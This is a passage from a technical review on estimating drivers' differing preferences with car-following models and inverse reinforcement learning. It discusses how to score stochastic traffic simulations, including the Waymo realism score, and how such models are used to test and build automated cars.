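A parameter can also be hard to estimate because the data include no situations in which it has much effect. Suppose one driver wants to go 20 m/s on an open road and another wants 40 m/s, and both are in a jam at 5 m/s. In the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and the usual exponent of 4, their accelerations differ by about 0.005 m/s². The random errors in Zhang and Sun's individual and hierarchical fits were around 0.2 m/s². Averaging such errors down to the size of the difference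 would take about 1,300 independent readings, or nearly two hours of jam if errors take five seconds to fade. At 18 m/s with plenty of space ahead, the two drivers' accelerations would differ by an easily detectable 0.9 m/s².

Recordings from a jam give only a lower bound on desired speed, as Kesting and Treiber note, so the fitted value depends on the fitting method. For one car driver, Zhang and Sun's two fits with independent errors gave desired speeds of 15.6 and 29.6 m/s, while the fits with correlated errors gave 15.7 and 18.9 m/s. They also found that with a strong prior, the fitted value stayed close to the prior.

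Estimating each of the other IDM parameters requires data from a particular driving situation. Zhang and Sun list steady following for the headway and standstill distance, free acceleration for the maximum acceleration, and approaching a slower vehicle for the comfortable braking rate. Treiber and Kesting recommend models in which each situation depends on a different parameter, because it is then clear in advance which values a dataset can't determine.

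*Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) reports a similar failure in another model, which has a parameter for how strongly drivers respond to the difference between their speed and the leader's. The fit reduced this parameter to 0.001, the lowest value allowed. The paper attributes the result to congestion, where speed differences vary little, so the low value may not mean that these drivers ignored the leader's speed.

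Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, examined this problem mathematically for four models. Given error-free data, the parameters of all four can be recovered from almost any starting conditions. Steady following is an exception. One of the models is

$$\dot v = k_1(s - \tau v) + k_2(u - v),$$

where $s$ is the gap, $v$ the driver's speed, $u$ the leader's speed and $\tau$ the desired headway. When the driver follows at exactly the desired headway and the leader's speed is constant, both brackets are zero. The driver may respond to disturbances strongly or weakly, and the recording looks the same.

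A leader who varies speed usually, but not always, solves this. In one simulated case, Wang and colleagues found that setting $k_1$ to 1 or 0.001 gave the same trajectory even though the leader's speed changed. The car started at its desired headway, and $k_2$ happened to have the value that keeps it there whatever the leader does, so $k_1$ was always multiplied by zero.

Measurement errors make the parameters even harder to identify. The best fits to real data leave a mean squared gap error of 1 to 2 m². When Wang and colleagues allowed trajectories to differ by up to 1 m², clearly different parameter sets became indistinguishable in all four models, including the IDM.

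### How far ahead does the driver plan?

Two drivers with the same cost function can also drive differently because one of them looks further ahead. In their 2022 follow-up to stochastic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Ozkan and Ma try to separate this effect from differences in preference. They start from resource rationality, the idea in cognitive science that people decide as well as their limited mental resources allow. In their model, the limit is the planning horizon, which is how many seconds ahead the driver looks when minimising the cost.

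The program cuts the recordings into 12-second segments and sorts them into the same three driving conditions as the earlier method. It tries horizons of 2, 3 and 4 seconds on each segment, dividing it into six, four or three pieces. For each horizon, it fits a set of weights and records the remaining difference between the features of the lowest-cost curves and those of the driver's. It keeps the horizon with the smallest difference, along with its weights. The share of segments assigned to each horizon becomes that horizon's probability, and a t-copula describes the weights that go with it. In a simulation, the program draws a horizon and a matching set of weights at every step.

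Ozkan and Ma tested the model on 270 simulator trips by one person, using the same design as the earlier study. The model's errors were 1.28 m/s for speed and 0.51 m/s² for acceleration. The probabilities of the three horizons differed between scenarios, which Ozkan and Ma interpret as evidence that the driver's mental resources change over time.

But a longer horizon can look the same as a different preference. Suppose a driver's gap is $g$ metres too long behind a leader at the same speed. The driver chooses one constant acceleration for the next $N$ seconds, and the gap error counts $\rho$ times as much as squared acceleration. The acceleration with the lowest cost is

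$$a = \frac{\rho\, g N^2/6}{1+\rho N^4/20}.$$

With $g = 5$ m, a driver who plans 2 seconds ahead with $\rho = 0.1$ accelerates at 0.31 m/s². A driver who plans 4 seconds ahead with $\rho = 0.033$ accelerates at the same rate, because the same acceleration closes much more of the gap over four seconds. The first driver appears to care three times as much about the gap as the second. Recordings with larger or smaller gaps would not distinguish the two drivers, since both accelerations are proportional to $g$.

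Ozkan and Ma's example shows signs of this ambiguity. In the training segment they plot, the predicted trajectories approach the real one with all three horizons. The choice of horizon then depends on small differences in the remaining mismatch, and this measure may favour short horizons. Suppose the real driver matches the leader's speed while the model accelerates at 0.5 m/s². The model's squared speed difference from the leader adds up to 0.7 over two seconds and 5.3 over four. Ozkan and Ma rescale the features to between 0 and 1 but don't say whether they do so separately for each horizon.

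They also don't report testing the same model with a fixed horizon, so the low errors don't show that the varying horizon helped. A better test would use something the driver can see coming, such as a leader approaching a red light. A driver who plans 4 seconds ahead should ease off about 2 seconds earlier than one who plans 2 seconds ahead, whatever their weights.

### Rules that everyone follows

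Constraints also hide preferences. On a road where everyone obeys a limit of 100 km/h, a driver who would like to go 130 looks the same as one who is happy at 100. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, by Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), tries to separate constraints that apply to everyone from the preferences of each group.

The method sorts trajectories into groups by expectation-maximisation, as in earlier sections, and learns weights for each group. It then calculates how much forbidding each unvisited state would raise the probability of the recorded trajectories. Forbidding a state removes the trajectories that pass through it from the normalising term, so the recorded ones become more probable. The gain is large if the state lies on a route that people would otherwise have taken. The method keeps adding constraints until the gain falls below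 a threshold.

Shah and colleagues tested this on small simulated grids with impassable water. One kind of traveller preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and each kind supplied ten unlabelled trajectories. On a 25-cell grid, the inferred constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, or less than one wrong cell on average. Two older methods that assume a single kind of traveller had errors of 0.25 and 0.36.

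Separating the preferences contributed little to this result. When Shah and colleagues ran their method with one group instead of two, its error over 50 datasets averaged 0.0267 rather than 0.0233. Adding the second group made a dataset of 20 trajectories only about twice as probable, which is too little evidence to convince someone who didn't already know there were two kinds of traveller.

The method also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because nobody had entered them. It might likewise treat driving at 40 km/h on an empty motorway as impossible, when people merely dislike it. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the method handles only absolute prohibitions, so it can't represent a speed limit that people occasionally break.

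### When is a difference a preference?

A cost function always leaves something out, and its fitted weights partly reflect whatever is missing. If a model has no feature for passengers, a parent driving gently because a baby is asleep in the back will get a high weight on acceleration. Adding the feature might make the difference between this parent and other drivers disappear.

The parent does want a smooth ride that day, so the weight still describes a preference, though not a lasting one. A sceptic could always suggest that some further feature explains any remaining difference, but a claim about preference makes sense once the researcher says what else is held equal. For example, the claim could be that one driver would accept harder acceleration than another to save five seconds, in the same car and traffic, with the same passengers.

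Experiments can hold many of these things equal:

| Design | What it rules out | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone drives the same vehicle | Brakes, engine and size | Skill, and familiarity with the vehicle |
| Each driver repeats the same scenario | Traffic, and chance differences between runs | Weights that only another scenario would reveal |
| Each driver faces several scenarios | Weights that compensate for each other | Anything that no scenario varies |

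Driving time is limited, so repeating one scenario leaves less time for others. Thirty runs of one scenario would measure a driver's log-odds at one merge very precisely but would not identify the two weights behind them. A dozen runs, three in each of four scenarios, would be more informative about preferences. The strongest check is to fit the weights in some scenarios and predict the same driver's behavior in the others.

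Changing how the vehicle responds may reveal the most about a driver's preferences. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant, even without assuming a particular form for it. For a driver, the two environments could be the same van empty and fully loaded. But the proof requires preferences to stay the same, and a driver may want to drive more gently with a fragile load.

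### When prediction is enough

Much of this doesn't matter for predicting the next few seconds in familiar traffic. If two sets of parameters produce the same gaps, either will do, and a traffic engineer doesn't need to know whether a truck keeps its distance because of its driver or its brakes. Tran and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on held-out trips as evidence of how well a model predicts the same population on the same network. They ask for interventions, or data whose true parameters are known, to show that a method recovers preferences.

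The difference matters in practice when conditions change. The three explanations of driver A agree at the original merge but give 38%, 88% and 5% on the shorter ramp. A driver who keeps a long gap because of slow reactions might welcome a shorter one from a cruise control that reacts faster, while someone who simply likes space would not.

When no further data are available, a modeller has to choose among the explanations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into those that use any reward that fits, those that guard against the worst case, and those that average over the rewards that fit. They favour averaging but show that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally makes some behaviours more likely than others before any behaviour is observed. Their method corrects this and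 then plans with the average reward. This is a sensible way to decide under uncertainty, but an average over explanations of one person's behaviour may not match what that person wants.

Some predictions don't depend on which explanation is chosen. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain questions about new conditions have a definite answer even when the reward can't be uniquely determined. For instance, all three explanations of driver A imply that a longer wait would make A go first more often, and they differ only in how much more often.

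## How can one tell whether a stochastic driver model is better?

Most car-following studies score predictions by root-mean-square error, which measures how far a predicted trajectory is from the recorded one. A stochastic model predicts a distribution of trajectories, and it can score worse on this measure because it gets the distribution right.

### Why squared error rewards the average

A deterministic model can have a lower mean squared error than a stochastic model that matches the population exactly. Suppose half of drivers always keep a headway of 0.8 s and the other half always keep 2.0 s. A deterministic model that predicts 1.4 s for everyone is always off by 0.6 s, so its mean squared error is 0.36 s², even though no driver keeps that headway. A stochastic model that draws 0.8 s or 2.0 s with equal probability matches the population, but half of its draws are off by 1.2 s, so its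 mean squared error is 0.72 s², twice as high.

Squared error is higher for the stochastic model because each random draw adds the forecast's own variance to the error. Averaging the draws before comparing them with the data removes this extra error, but it also removes the variation. The average draw is 1.4 s, so both models then have a squared error of 0.36 s². Neither way of using squared error can show that the stochastic model is better.

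### Scoring the whole forecast

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the full forecast distribution with the value $y$ that actually occurred:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbb 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the value is at most $x$, the indicator $\mathbb 1$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $y$, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. The first term on the right penalises draws that are far from the truth, and the second reduces that penalty for forecasts that are spread out.

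Suppose the driver keeps 0.8 s. Draws from the true distribution are on average 0.6 s from that value and 0.6 s from each other, so the CRPS is $0.6-0.3=0.3$ s. The fixed forecast of 1.4 s is also 0.6 s from that value, but it has no spread, so its CRPS is 0.6 s. A driver who keeps 2.0 s gives the same two scores. The CRPS therefore ranks the true distribution above the fixed forecast, whereas the squared error ranks it below.

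For a deterministic forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error, so it can compare both kinds of model on one scale. But beating a deterministic model is easy. Let each driver's headway also vary around its target with a standard deviation of 0.2 s, as in the earlier example, and add a pooled model that has one target and a lot of action noise:

| Forecast | Squared error of one draw | CRPS | Headways inside the central 50% interval |
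|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.4 s | 0.40 s² | 0.60 s | – |
| Pooled model with action noise | 0.80 s² | 0.38 s | 19% |
| True mixture of drivers | 0.80 s² | 0.36 s | 50% |
| Forecast for the right driver | 0.08 s² | 0.11 s | 50% |

Adding plain noise to the pooled model produces almost all of the improvement from 0.60 to 0.36 s, even though that model misrepresents what drivers want. A study that compares a distribution of cost functions only with a deterministic model could therefore attribute an improvement to varied preferences when any noise would have produced it.

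Likelihood separates the second and third rows more clearly. It is the probability density that the forecast gave to what happened, and modellers usually sum its logarithm over all observations. On average, the true mixture makes each recorded headway about 1.6 times as probable as the pooled model does. For ten different drivers, the factor is almost 100. A single event to which the model gave zero probability makes the total minus infinity. The model therefore needs some noise, because a deterministic model gives zero probability to everything except its exact prediction.

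Coverage, in the last column, is the share of observations that fall inside the model's interval. A 50% interval should contain about half of them. The pooled model's 50% interval contains only 19%, while its 90% interval contains 99%, so a modeller should check more than one width. Coverage alone can't show which model is better, because the true mixture and the forecast for the right driver both have perfect coverage, but the forecast for the right driver is far more precise.

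Whether a model looks better also depends on which quantity one compares. In simulations by Zhang and Sun, the real acceleration stayed easily within the band of the model with independent errors, but the simulated speeds and gaps still drifted away from the real ones.

Scores computed moment by moment also can't show whether a simulated driver behaves consistently over time. If a model of the two drivers who never vary draws a new headway for each of ten trips, every trip still gets the perfect CRPS of 0.3 s. If we score the average headway over the ten trips instead, this model gets 0.49 s, while a model that draws the headway once per driver still gets 0.3 s.

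### The best of many samples

Another popular score is computed by drawing several trajectories from the model and counting only the one closest to the recording. Huang, Wu and Lv's freeway comparison used a version with the model's three most probable trajectories. Counting only the closest trajectory is meant to avoid penalizing a model for also predicting other plausible futures, but it doesn't penalize bad guesses either.

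Suppose 10% of drivers go first at a merge and 90% give way, and a model gets six tries to match what a driver did. A model with the correct probabilities succeeds 94.7% of the time. A model that assigns a 39% probability to going first succeeds 99.2% of the time, because its six tries nearly always include both the rare choice and the common one.

Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied the same effect for continuous quantities. They show that with many samples, the density with the best score is roughly the square root of the true density, rescaled to a total of one. In a test with a bell curve and 256 samples, this square root did score best, although it is a bell curve with a standard deviation 41% too large. A model with the best score may therefore vary too much, and Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting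 the log-likelihood alongside this score.

### New trips or new drivers?

A model with separate parameters for each driver makes two kinds of claim, and they need different test data.

One claim for a stochastic model is that it describes individual drivers. A modeller can test this by fitting the parameters to some of a driver's trips and predicting others, preferably from another day. Random clips from a single drive are unsuitable because they overlap too much, as in the freeway comparison. The natural comparison is with a model fitted to the population rather than to the individual driver. If the personal parameters don't predict new trips better than that model does, they mostly describe the trips used to fit them.

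The other claim is that the model correctly describes how drivers differ. Testing this requires drivers whose data were not used to fit the model. The model has to forecast their behaviour from the population distribution, and each driver's trips have to be scored together. In the earlier merge example, half the drivers go first with probability 0.88 and half with probability 0.12. If merges are scored one at a time, the pooled model and the correct population model tie exactly, because both predict 50%. When two merges by the same driver are scored together, the population model makes the pair about 1.2 times as probable as the pooled model does, taking the geometric mean over pairs. Fifty new drivers with two merges each would favour the population model by a factor of about 7,000.

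For this second test, the number of drivers matters more than the hours of driving. With ten held-out drivers, the estimated standard deviation between drivers is uncertain by about 24%, even if each driver's headway is known perfectly. With 100 drivers, the uncertainty is 7%.

A modeller can also combine the two tests by giving the model the first few seconds of a new driver's trip, then a minute, then several trips, and plotting how the forecast improves.

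### Ten pairs, left out one at a time

Morales and Ferreri's October 2026 study tested its model on new drivers by predicting each pair with weights fitted to the other nine pairs. The scores for how highly the model ranked each pair's actual choices averaged 0.898 and ranged from 0.848 to 0.934, where 0.5 is chance. With about 118 candidates at each instant, the model ranked about 8 to 18 of them above what the drivers did.

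The narrow range shows that each pair's driving could be explained by the weights from the other nine pairs, so the drivers had something in common.

But the score of 0.898 doesn't show that the ten pairs share one cost function. Morales and Ferreri did not fit weights to each pair separately, so there is no personalised score to compare it with. Ranking is also a coarse measure, because many candidates are probably bad for anybody, such as those heading for a wall, and a model can score well by putting those last. Doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking can't show whether some pairs are more consistent than others. The vehicles were limited to 1.24 m/s, which hides differences between people who would have liked to go faster.

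A high ranking score is compatible with far too little variation. In the clear corridor, the sideways distance between the simulated vehicles had a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.18 m, compared with 0.44 to 0.45 m for the human pairs. (Some of this may come from the weights that they changed after fitting.)

Morales and Ferreri measured such mismatches with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into another. They calculated it between the simulation and all the human pairs together and, for comparison, between each human pair and the other nine. For speed, the simulation was 0.05 to 0.07 m/s from the humans, closer than a typical pair was to the rest (0.08 to 0.11 m/s). For sideways distance, it was 0.20 to 0.28 m from the humans, farther than a typical pair was from the rest (0.08 to 0.13 m).

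This measure can miss how drivers differ. A simulated pair that exactly matched the pooled behavior of all the human pairs would have a distance of zero, although no real pair behaves like that. A model of varied drivers should also produce simulated pairs that are about as far from each other as real pairs are.

### Does the traffic come out right?

A model can pass these tests on single vehicles and still simulate traffic incorrectly, because one slow or abrupt driver affects everyone behind. According to *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation*, the most common way to put varied drivers into a simulation is to add random variation around average parameter values. The modeller has to choose the shape of that variation.

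Punzo and Montanino (2020), in *A two-level probabilistic approach for validation of stochastic traffic simulations*, tested how much it matters which description of driver differences a simulation uses. They fitted a car-following model and a lane-changing model to the recorded trajectory of every vehicle in three traffic scenarios from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80. From the fitted parameters, they built several descriptions of these differences, ran simulations with each, and compared the resulting traffic patterns with the observed ones.

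Normal distributions, the usual choice, could not reproduce the observed congestion. Punzo and Montanino found that independent uniform distributions, which make every value within a range equally likely, were the most robust. Correlations between parameters mattered more as congestion increased, but in light traffic including them led to overfitting.

That last result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to draw a driver's parameters jointly, because some of the correlation between individually fitted parameters comes from fitting errors that offset each other and may not carry over to other traffic. Uniform distributions may have succeeded only because a range without long tails is a safe choice when the true shape is unknown, so their success doesn't mean that drivers' preferences are uniformly distributed.

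### Realism scores for simulated traffic

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known public test of simulated traffic, which comes from the self-driving company Waymo. A simulator gets about one second of a recorded scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. For each road user, the test uses the 32 versions to build histograms of quantities such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, then looks up how probable the recorded values are. The realism score is a weighted average of these likelihoods. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists ten quantities in the 2025 version, including running red lights.

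Variation raises a model's score on the test, as it should in a test of stochastic models. Montali and colleagues tested a neural network that replanned ten times a second. It scored 0.338 when they repeated its most probable plan 32 times, and 0.421 when they sampled varied plans instead. But adding meaningless random noise also helped a model in which everyone keeps a constant velocity, raising its score from 0.287 to 0.324.

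Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, give recent scores on the 2025 version:

| Simulator | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.399 |
| Lu and colleagues' model | 0.715 |
| TrajTok | 0.785 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.786 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.833 |

The best simulators' scores are almost 90% of the way from the score of a constant-velocity model to that of a copy of the recording. The copy scores below 1 because the test treats the moments of a trip as independent. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that the rule-based traffic simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the test.

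Lu and colleagues' model is closest to the subject here, since it gives every road user separate weights for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Its lower score is weak evidence on whether separate weights help. They attribute the gap between it and the leading models mainly to collisions and leaving the road, and their score of 0.715 already includes picking the best of 128 candidates.

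In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse considers it a serious fault that collisions and leaving the road count for half of the total score. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors. An exact copy of the recordings scored 0.82. The same copy without any collisions or road departures scored 0.72, which would put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

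For this reason, *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) uses the Waymo score to complement its main measure, the share of valid scenes. Montali and colleagues note, however, that distracted drivers and collisions exist, and that a simulator without them leaves out rare events that are part of real driving, but this argument holds only if the recorded collisions are real.

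Another problem is that the score averages the likelihoods of the scenes, not their logarithms. Suppose that 4% of scenes contain a collision and nothing in the first second shows which ones. A simulator with collisions in 4% of its runs gives the actual outcome an average probability of $0.96^2+0.04^2=0.92$. A simulator that never has a collision scores higher, at 0.96. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than the true probabilities. The CRPS and the log-likelihood are proper, but an average of plain likelihoods is not.

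*Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) reports a related fault in a likelihood score for the number of vehicles entering a scene. The score was highest for scenes that no vehicle entered. The paper replaces that score with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the simulated and real distributions directly and is zero only when they are identical.

Several recent papers show why one realism score is not enough. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had more collisions and completed fewer of its tasks than the alternatives. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, found that steering a simulator with safety rules cut its collision rate from 4.7% to 4.2% but slightly lowered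 its realism score. They also measure failures among all moving road users, because the Waymo score covers only selected ones. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as a training reward, so a high score for the trained model is not independent evidence of realism.

Above all, the Waymo test cannot show whether a simulator gets the differences between drivers right. It provides only one second of each driver's past and one recording of what that driver did next. It also doesn't account for timing, as Cornelisse points out. A simulator in which each driver keeps one style for eight seconds could produce the same histograms and score as one in which every driver changes style each second.

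### What a fair comparison needs

A study that wants to show that varied cost functions improve on a single one needs four things:

- **Equal features.** Both models use the same features, driving conditions and desired gap, so that they differ only in whether the weights vary.
- **Equal information about the driver.** If one model adapts to 15 seconds of a test driver's motion, the other may use the same 15 seconds, for instance to adjust the desired headway.
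- **A baseline with action noise.** The single-cost model produces a distribution too, with noise fitted to the same data and correlated over several seconds.
- **A test of the spread.** The study compares real and simulated variation between drivers, between trips by one driver, and within a trip, and scores the forecasts with a proper rule.

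## How are varied drivers used in traffic simulation and automated cars?

Developers test automated cars in simulated traffic, and the results depend on how the other simulated drivers behave. A car that merges smoothly among identical, polite drivers may fail among drivers who tailgate or hesitate. On a real road, the car also has to estimate the driving style of the people around it. Some researchers also want it to copy its owner's style.

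Developers of traffic simulations can either use recordings to learn how drivers differ or choose the differences themselves. HAD-Gen learned the differences from recordings for three groups of drivers, and Lu and colleagues' July 2026 model learns them for every vehicle.

### Inferring weights for each vehicle

The program first scores eight seconds of a vehicle's recorded driving on safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Each score is a sum of penalties, so a high speed score means the vehicle drove slowly. Staying on the road is easier on a highway than on a narrow street, so the program then subtracts the average score of vehicles in the same map setting and divides by the standard deviation.

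Let $G$ be one of these standardised scores and $\lambda$ the weight to infer. Lu and colleagues combine a bell-shaped prior with a factor that favours weights under which the recorded driving earns a high reward:

$$p(\lambda\mid G)\ \propto\ e^{-\lambda^2/2}\;e^{\lambda G}\ \propto\ e^{-(\lambda-G)^2/2}.$$

The inferred weight follows a bell curve centred on the vehicle's own score, $G$, with a standard deviation of 1. For a car that scores one standard deviation above average for slow driving, the weights average about 1, but 16% of them would be below zero.

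This looks like maximum-entropy IRL, but it leaves out the normalising term $Z$, which accounts for the other trajectories the driver could have taken. Suppose the scores of the available trajectories follow a standard bell curve, and a driver scores 1 on each of four trips. With $Z$, the estimated weight would be 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.45. Without it, the estimate would be 4 and the standard deviation would still be 1, so more trips like these would raise the estimate without making it more certain.

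Lu and colleagues say they do not claim to recover the driver's real preferences. The weights also depend on traffic, because the program corrects only for the map. For example, a car stuck in a queue gets a high weight on slow driving even if its driver wants to go faster.

To generate traffic, a neural network turns random numbers into a trajectory in ten steps, using the vehicle's recent motion, the map and the weights. During training, the program hides some or all of the weights in most cases, so an engineer can later set one weight and leave the others open. To strengthen that weight's effect, the program calculates each step with and without it and multiplies the difference by 2.5.

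Lu and colleagues raised one weight at a time and measured how much the matching score changed:

| Weight raised | Control without steering | Weight alone | Weight with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.06 | +0.29 | +0.66 |
| Staying on the road | +0.06 | +0.24 | +0.61 |
| Low speed | −3.33 | +3.21 | +8.15 |
| Gentle acceleration | +4.77 | +4.19 | +8.76 |

Speed clearly responds, but the acceleration result is harder to interpret because the control changed more than the version with the weight alone. Lu and colleagues describe the control as near zero for all four weights, but that description does not match these numbers. They attribute the weak response of the first two weights to the rarity of events such as collisions, which leaves the network little to learn from.

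A better score can also be misleading. In an early version, 76% of the vehicles that the program steered towards low speed got an excellent speed score because they had practically stopped. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. Giving more weight to staying on the road improved the training score, but a direct measure of leaving the road got slightly worse.

Drawing all four weights from the prior would give a simulation varied drivers, but it would not reproduce the variation in the recordings. The prior has a standard deviation of 1, while the weights inferred from recordings have a standard deviation of about 1.4 because they combine real differences in score with the added noise. The prior also treats the four weights as independent.

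### Drawing the weights at random

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) chose for themselves how their simulated drivers would vary. Their benchmark, published in May, includes drivers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One network controls all the vehicles in a scene. At the start of each training run, every vehicle is assigned ten reward coefficients, drawn at random from fixed ranges. The network receives these coefficients as an input, so it learns to drive for any combination of them.

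Once the network is trained, setting the coefficients to fixed values produces a particular driving style. Distelzweig and colleagues defined an aggressive, a normal and a cautious driver. For example, the basic penalty for a collision is 0.2 for the aggressive driver and 3 for the other two.

This method needs no recordings of human preferences, and the simulated drivers react to the car under test. But nobody fitted the coefficient ranges to real people. The program draws each coefficient independently and uniformly, so one driver in 25 is in both the lowest fifth for how much they mind collisions and the highest fifth for how much they mind rough driving. This combination is probably much rarer on real roads.

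The variety did not make the traffic more realistic either. On the 2024 Waymo realism test, a mixture of the three styles scored 0.67 in the benchmark's difficult scenes. Vehicles that all followed the IDM with the same parameters also scored 0.67. A network that imitated recorded driving scored 0.74.

In *MAPLE*, Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues (2026) reward simulated drivers for behaving differently from one another, whether or not real drivers differ in those ways.

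### What happened when automated drivers met unfamiliar styles?

Distelzweig and colleagues tested several planners, the programs that decide how an automated car drives. One had learned entirely by driving among copies of itself, with a fixed reward for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Another was a hybrid, which considers 15 cautious trajectories based on the IDM and turns to the self-taught planner only if all of them fail. The test used 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles. The table shows how often each planner caused a collision and how often it reached its goal:

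| Surrounding traffic | Self-taught: collisions | Self-taught: reached goal | Hybrid: collisions | Hybrid: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-taught planner | 0.5% | 97% | 0.9% | 85% |
| Aggressive | 0.9% | 96% | 0.2% | 82% |
| Normal | 3.4% | 89% | 1.1% | 81% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 76% | 1.7% | 67% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 64% | 14.6% | 57% |

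The self-taught planner caused about twelve times as many collisions among cautious drivers as among copies of itself. It had few collisions among aggressive drivers, probably because they drive much as it does. It had little chance to learn how to respond when another driver hesitates. The 21.2% collision rate with replayed recordings is less informative about the effect of driving style, because a replayed vehicle follows its recorded path even when the automated car is in the way.

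Even with training extended to 100 billion steps, the collision rate in IDM traffic remained roughly ten times the rate among copies. Adding comfort and lane-keeping to the reward widened the gap.

One possible remedy is to train the planner itself under random coefficients. Distelzweig and colleagues cite GigaFlow, an earlier system that did this over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, and describe the resulting drivers as robust. Their own comparison across traffic styles demonstrates the failure but does not test this remedy, because it includes no planner trained this way.

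Estimating how often a planner will crash requires realistic proportions of each driving style, but training it to cope with unfamiliar drivers may not, as long as every style appears often enough. If we weight the self-taught planner's collision rate for each of the three styles by that style's share of traffic, the overall rate is about 1.7% with 80% aggressive drivers and 10% of each other style. With 80% cautious drivers and 10% of each other style, it is about 5.2%. The estimate roughly triples when the assumed mix changes, and only data on real drivers can show which mix is right.

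### Learning about a stranger by watching

An automated car on a real road starts without information about the preferences of the driver next to it, but it can base a first estimate on drivers in general and update that estimate as it observes the driver's behavior.

In the earlier merge example, where bold drivers go first with probability 0.88 and cautious ones with 0.12, the car should start with a 50% chance that a given driver is bold. If the driver then goes first, Bayes' rule gives

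$$P(\text{bold}\mid\text{went first})=\frac{0.5\times0.88}{0.5\times0.88+0.5\times0.12}=0.88.$$

The chance that this driver will go first again is $0.88\times0.88+0.12\times0.12$, or 79%. If the driver does, there is a 98% chance that the driver is bold and an 87% chance that the driver will go first the next time. A pooled model would still predict 50% after a hundred observed merges.

The starting guess matters most when there are few observations of a driver. If only 10% of drivers were bold, seeing a driver go first once would raise the chance that this driver is bold to just 45%, and the chance that the driver goes first again would be 46%.

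An automated car rarely observes the same stranger merge twice, so it has to predict how a driver will merge from their other behaviour. If 60% of bold drivers and 20% of cautious ones follow the car ahead by less than one second, seeing a driver do this raises the chance that the driver is bold from 50% to 75%, and the chance that they will go first to 69%, before any merge has happened. This works only if the population model describes which traits occur together, as a hierarchical model can.

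### Estimating IDM parameters on the road

Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020), in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, applied this kind of updating to the IDM. For each vehicle, they estimated a desired speed and the size of the random error in its acceleration, using a method called a particle filter. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with many candidate pairs of values, called particles, spread evenly over a grid.
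2. At each time step, it uses the candidates to predict the vehicle's next position and compares the predictions with where the vehicle actually went.
3. It draws a new set of candidates from the old one, choosing those with accurate predictions more often.
4. It slightly changes some of the best candidates, so that the set does not settle on one value too early.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on 15 scenes from an American highway and 15 from German motorways, with 20 vehicles in each. These are the position errors after five seconds:

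| Model | American highway | German motorways |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, estimated for each vehicle | 5.9 m | 8.0 m |
| IDM, one earlier fit for everyone | 7.3 m | 35.1 m |
| Constant speed | 6.2 m | 2.4 m |

Estimating the parameters for each vehicle with a particle filter was more accurate than the single fit on both roads. However, the single fit was easy to beat on the motorways because its desired speed was only 64 km/h. Assuming that every car would keep its current speed was over three times as accurate there as the particle filter.

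Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the fixed values for headway and minimum gap may be to blame, which is plausible given how much drivers' gaps differ. The test may also overstate the method's accuracy. The filter appears, from the paper's description, to have used the same five seconds of driving that the model then had to reproduce, which would make this a test of fit rather than a forecast. The filter also took 30 seconds to process those five seconds, which is too slow for use in a moving car.

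A population distribution from a hierarchical model would be a better starting point than an even grid.

Later work kept the particle filter. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) also uses one to estimate IDM parameters, and mentions other researchers who used an extended Kalman filter. An extended Kalman filter describes its uncertainty with a single bell curve, so if a driver is either bold or cautious, its best guess could be someone in between. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) uses a particle filter in its merge planner because it can represent more complicated beliefs. More recently, Kong and colleagues replaced step-by-step filtering with a neural network.

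An automated car can also act to gather information for estimating another driver's reward function, as in work by Sadigh and colleagues that Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite.

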